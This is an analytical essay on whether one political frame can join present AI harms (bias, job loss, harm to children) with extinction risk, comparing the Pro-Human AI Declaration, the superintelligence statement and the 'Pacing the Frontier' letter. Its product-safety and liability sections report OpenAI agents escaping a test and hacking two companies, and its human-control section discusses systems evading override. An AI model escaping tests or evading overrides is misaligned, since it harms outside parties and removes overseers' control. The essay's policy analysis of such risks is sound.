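Van der Brug calls the United States "the big outlier" in electoral research because its elections involve only two parties. For countries with more parties, he distinguishes a party's reputation for competence from its association with an issue. Voters associate Green parties with the environment and radical right parties with immigration, even though many don't think these parties would handle those issues well. A small party could become associated with extinction risk in the same way, without convincing most voters that it should run the country.

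British politicians have not divided over AI along party lines as American ones have. Britain's AI institute began under the Conservatives, and a Labour minister later ruled out a focus on bias. In the United States, a Republican administration made a similar change.

The Conservatives also passed the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, in 2023, and Labour ministers now cite it when MPs ask about AI. In July 2025 Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that then had only a handful of MPs, promised to repeal the act. An umbrella message that included content rules would therefore have offended a smaller party in Britain that summer, while in the United States it risked offending the party that controlled the White House and Congress.

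## Could one frame hold both present harms and extinction risk?

A campaigner who can't find a list of AI harms that suits both parties could look for one idea that explains all the harms. Sociologists call such an idea a master frame when several movements can use it for their own causes. Campaigners have tried at least five, from legal liability to human dignity. Each connects some present harms to extinction risk, but none leads to a single law that would address all these harms.

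### How a master frame differs from a list

David Snow and Robert Benford set out the idea of a master frame in a 1992 chapter. In a later review, they explain that most frames cover one group's interests or a set of related problems, while a master frame is broad enough to influence what other movements think and do. A slogan that only one organisation can use is therefore not a master frame.

Civil rights is the standard example of one frame that covers several harms. Suppose a bus driver sends a Black passenger to the back, an employer pays a woman less than a man doing the same job, and a man in a wheelchair can't enter a courthouse because it has no ramp. Unlike a list, the rights frame gives these problems one cause and one kind of remedy. Society denies some citizens what it owes to all of them, and the remedy is a legal guarantee of equal treatment. The laws can still differ, since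 a law requiring ramps wouldn't raise the woman's pay.

In *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement*, Morris (1999) writes that the American movement became a model because it was so effective and visible. Later movements may have borrowed its frame partly because they had seen it win, but no AI frame has that advantage yet.

A master frame can also be too narrow. Benford and Snow cite research on Chile, where the left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and excluded feminism. The "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s could include feminists and others. They also cite a study that attributes the rights frame's success within the civil rights movement to money, the favour of political elites and the repression of rival groups, rather than to the frame's appeal. An AI frame could likewise spread because someone pays for it. The Future of Life Institute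 planned to spend up to $8 million on its Protect What's Human campaign, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*.

A campaigner can judge any candidate frame by whether it explains each harm, whether it leads to a remedy that addresses each harm, and whom it puts off.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a good source of candidates because its 33 principles draw on all five. A coalition of unions, churches, parents' groups and AI campaigners published it in March 2026. The table shows rough verdicts on the first two questions.

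| Frame | Harm it explains best | Usual remedy | What the remedy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accountability | Biased lending | Lawsuits and penalties | Job loss, and any disaster too big to pay for |
| Human control | Loss of control | Off-switches and human override | Propaganda, job loss |
| Concentration of power | Job loss | Competition law, shared profits | A race between many companies |
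| Product safety | Harm to children | Tests before release | Job loss, escapes during testing |
| Human dignity | Job loss, AI companions | Labels and limits on use | Loss of control |

### Company accountability and legal liability

Legal liability for developers was the Center for AI Safety's main example, in June 2023, of a solution that different AI risks could share.

This remedy suits biased lending. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a mortgage because it learned from old records that favoured other neighbourhoods. Her loss can be measured in money, and the bank can afford to compensate her. The prospect of many such claims gives the bank and the software company a reason to check the program in advance. Her main difficulty is proving the bias, because an unfair rejection looks much like a fair one until someone compares it with thousands of others.

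Liability is a weaker deterrent against loss of control, because a company can't lose more than it has and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Suppose the owners of a company worth $1 trillion think a new system has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the owners can lose only their company, so their expected loss is $10 billion. If they expect to earn $50 billion from the system, the threat of a lawsuit won't stop them.

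Smaller accidents are different. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. If both victims could recover their losses, AI companies would have a reason to build better test environments. Liability could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe, provided that smaller accidents come first and companies learn from them. The declaration's signatories also want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Prison can threaten executives even if their company is bankrupt, but only if they expect courts to survive the catastrophe.

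The frame hardly applies to a clerk who loses her job to a program that works as advertised, because nobody has sold a faulty product or broken a promise to her. Misinformation fits only partly, because a court might hold a company responsible for its chatbot's false medical advice but would probably blame a propagandist for his own lies.

Accountability is popular, and many ethics researchers have asked for it. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. Distrust of the companies also helps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that across the five countries in Seismic's survey, 42% of people believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they did. An accountability frame would put off the companies, and perhaps people who expect lawsuits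 to delay useful products. Engagious did not include liability among the six policies it tested, so its focus groups can't show whether conservatives like it as much as liberals do.

### Human control

The first section of the declaration describes human control as "non-negotiable" and calls for an off-switch in every powerful system. Human control is the frame that best explains runaway AI, and it also explains part of what is wrong when a bank's program rejects someone and no employee can reverse the decision.

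A "loss of control" frame fails when people use AI to hurt others. A propagandist has full control of the system that writes his false stories, and a manager has full control of the one that replaces his clerks. A campaigner could say that the public has lost control of such people, but then "control" means democratic power over companies, which an off-switch would not provide.

The Center for AI Safety offered human override as a second shared solution. It quoted the AI Now Institute's demand that people be able to "intercede in order to override a decision" that might cause harm. A loan officer with that power could rescue a borrower whose rejection looked wrong. The officer would probably miss a bias that appears only across many applicants, and might share it. An override is useful against a runaway system only if the system can't evade it, which extinction campaigners doubt. The two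 problems share a remedy in name, but overriding a loan decision requires a rule about bank staff, while overriding a runaway system requires an engineering method that may not exist yet.

Very few people reject the general idea that humanity must remain in control of AI. Hardin reports that 83% agreed with it, more than agreed with any other principle in the declaration. The accompanying poll also found that Americans preferred human control to speed by eight to one. Critics such as Timnit Gebru might still object that the phrase focuses on machines instead of their builders.

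### Concentration of power

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute used this frame when the declaration appeared, accusing AI companies of concentrating power "within a handful of billionaires and their machines" (Hardin). The frame suits job loss, because the clerk can ask why the company's owners should keep everything they save on her wages. It can also explain some bias, because if every bank buys the same program, a borrower it wrongly rejects can't get a loan from any of them.

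The link between market concentration and extinction risk is less clear. One company with no rivals could release a dangerous system without anyone to stop it. But ten rivals might each cut corners to stay ahead, and breaking up a large company could create more of them. Antitrust law, the usual remedy for concentration, may even make a slowdown in AI development harder. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who supports preparing for a slowdown, says that coordinating one would raise antitrust issues. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Congress might have to relax it to address extinction risk even while it is being enforced to address concentration.

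The frame could also sound left-wing, since inequality sharply divides the parties and messages about it did badly in Seismic's test. But power covers more than income, and a conservative who is unmoved by inequality may still fear a government or company that uses AI to control people. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed a declaration that opposes AI monopolies.

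### Product safety

The declaration's signatories say chatbots should be tested before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. The comparison works well for harm to children, because a company can test how a chatbot replies to a distressed teenager, fix any faults, and test it again. It also works for biased lending, since an inspector can send a lending program thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or race.

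Tests for loss of control may give the wrong answer. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes said that researchers can check whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". A test before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule against selling untested systems would not have prevented the attack. Extinction campaigners who use this frame need rules that cover how companies build and test systems, as well as what they sell.

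Job loss is the harm this frame most clearly fails to cover, as it is for any testing law. Misinformation is nearly as hard to fit, because software that writes propaganda is doing exactly what its user wants.

Safety rules have broad support, and 69% in the declaration's poll wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. The frame might still alienate people who consider AI harmful by design, just as a drug company's promise of better trials would alienate people who oppose its whole business. It also relies on the word "safety", which has its own political associations.

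### Human dignity

Many of the declaration's religious supporters would probably be most comfortable with this frame. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people as companions and carers, then in most jobs, and adds that an influential fringe would replace humanity itself. This presents extinction as the last stage of a process that listeners can already see.

The dignity frame covers a part of job loss that the other frames miss. Wage insurance would pay a laid-off clerk's rent, but it wouldn't give her back the feeling that someone needed her. People in Seismic's focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that Americans worried about their prospects even though unemployment was only 4.2%. In the Engagious groups, the line "AI is dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives, so the idea appeals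 beyond the religious right.

Biased lending is an awkward case because a borrower may feel insulted when a program judges her by statistics, and even a perfectly fair program would do that. Her complaint about dignity is therefore about automation, and better data would not resolve it.

The remedies also address different problems. The declaration's signatories want labels on AI-generated content, and they oppose legal personhood for AI and chatbots that make children emotionally dependent. An AI system could comply with all these rules and still escape control. The frame might put off people who enjoy their chatbots' company or think an AI system might one day deserve rights.

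### What the coalition left out

An unusual range of people and groups endorsed the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Hardin writes that the coalition drafted it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

But the preamble and principles mention neither biased decisions nor extinction by name. They come closest to extinction in the prohibition on superintelligence and the phrase about replacing humanity, and they cover bias only with general words such as "trustworthiness" and "accountable". The coalition doesn't say why. It may have avoided bias as too partisan and extinction as too far-fetched, in which case it united people partly by leaving out the harms for which the ethics and extinction camps are best known.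 An ethics group that cares mainly about discrimination could sign every principle even though none of them requires anyone to look for it.

### The 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had earlier tried a different combination, with many harms and a single demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and extinction. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably".

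This fits together better than the Institute's 2023 pause letter because all the listed harms have the same cause. If nobody builds superintelligence, it can't take everyone's job or kill everyone. Under the second condition, the public could still refuse a superintelligent system that met the scientific condition, such as one that scientists agreed would be perfectly controllable but would leave most people without work.

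The statement is an umbrella message about future harms, and its single demand works only because the list leaves out present ones. The preamble opens by praising "innovative AI tools" and contrasts them with superintelligence. The bank's lending program and the software that replaced the clerk are both tools, so the prohibition would not apply to either.

Some signatories read it more broadly. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and earn fortunes from advertising, and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, described the same text as a request for adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause extinction. Both statements appear in the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). If Congress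 banned superintelligence but let chatbots keep advertising to children, the ban would meet Russell's request but might not address Gordon-Levitt's complaint.

The statement has attracted 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a poll the Institute released with it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who reject the status quo or have no opinion may not object to superintelligence under some rules.

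### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that named fewer harms and asked for less. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026).

The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

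The letter doesn't mention jobs, bias, misinformation, children or extinction. It could still supply a master frame, because rapid change makes several harms worse. A clerk has a better chance of retraining if AI takes ten years to learn her job instead of two, and researchers have more time to learn how to control a system before companies build the next one. Pacing helps with job loss, which most of the other candidate frames can't cover. But it wouldn't fix a biased lending program that a bank installed years ago, or stop a propagandist from using the models he already has.

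Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. He suspected that readers would think of models that break into other companies' computers, while signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the danger.

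The signatories' comments support both men. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down "to survive". A colleague who uses the name viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight an endless pause. The two could agree on preparing the tools but might disagree about using them once they existed.

By a rough count based on LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening of the first day. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad that the request was "consensus across labs", which somewhat overstated the agreement. Still, most of the other employees may never have considered the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Those endorsements could repel campaigners who blame the two companies for present harms and suspect them of wanting rules that protect their lead.

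### Does a frame for everyone lead to any policy?

A frame that people as different as Bannon and the teachers' union can support may commit them to very little. Polletta and Chen (2011) include clarity among the qualities that researchers have associated with successful frames, and "pro-human" isn't a clear instruction to a senator. Even the Project Liberty Institute noted when it signed the declaration that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

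The superintelligence statement is more definite but has a similar gap. The Center for AI Safety reported that Dean Ball and others criticised it for giving no details of how a prohibition would work. Scott Alexander, a blogger, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement to carry out such a prohibition, which fits Alexander's argument, although they may have begun before the statement appeared. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", explaining that the world needed a plan for how to slow AI development in case that became necessary.

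The history of civil rights also suggests that a master frame can explain why different demands belong together while each organisation makes its own. "Equal rights", for example, didn't specify how wide a ramp should be. In the name of human control, the union could ask for notice before layoffs, the parents' group for chatbot tests and the extinction group for limits on automated AI research.

This arrangement lets legislators choose among the demands. The declaration's principles include labels for AI-generated content, which would cost companies little, and a prohibition on superintelligence, which would cost them a great deal. A senator could vote for the labels, oppose the prohibition and truthfully tell voters she had supported a pro-human law. The coalition could prevent this by agreeing in advance which bills matter most, but its members would then have to settle the disagreements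 that the broad frame let them postpone.
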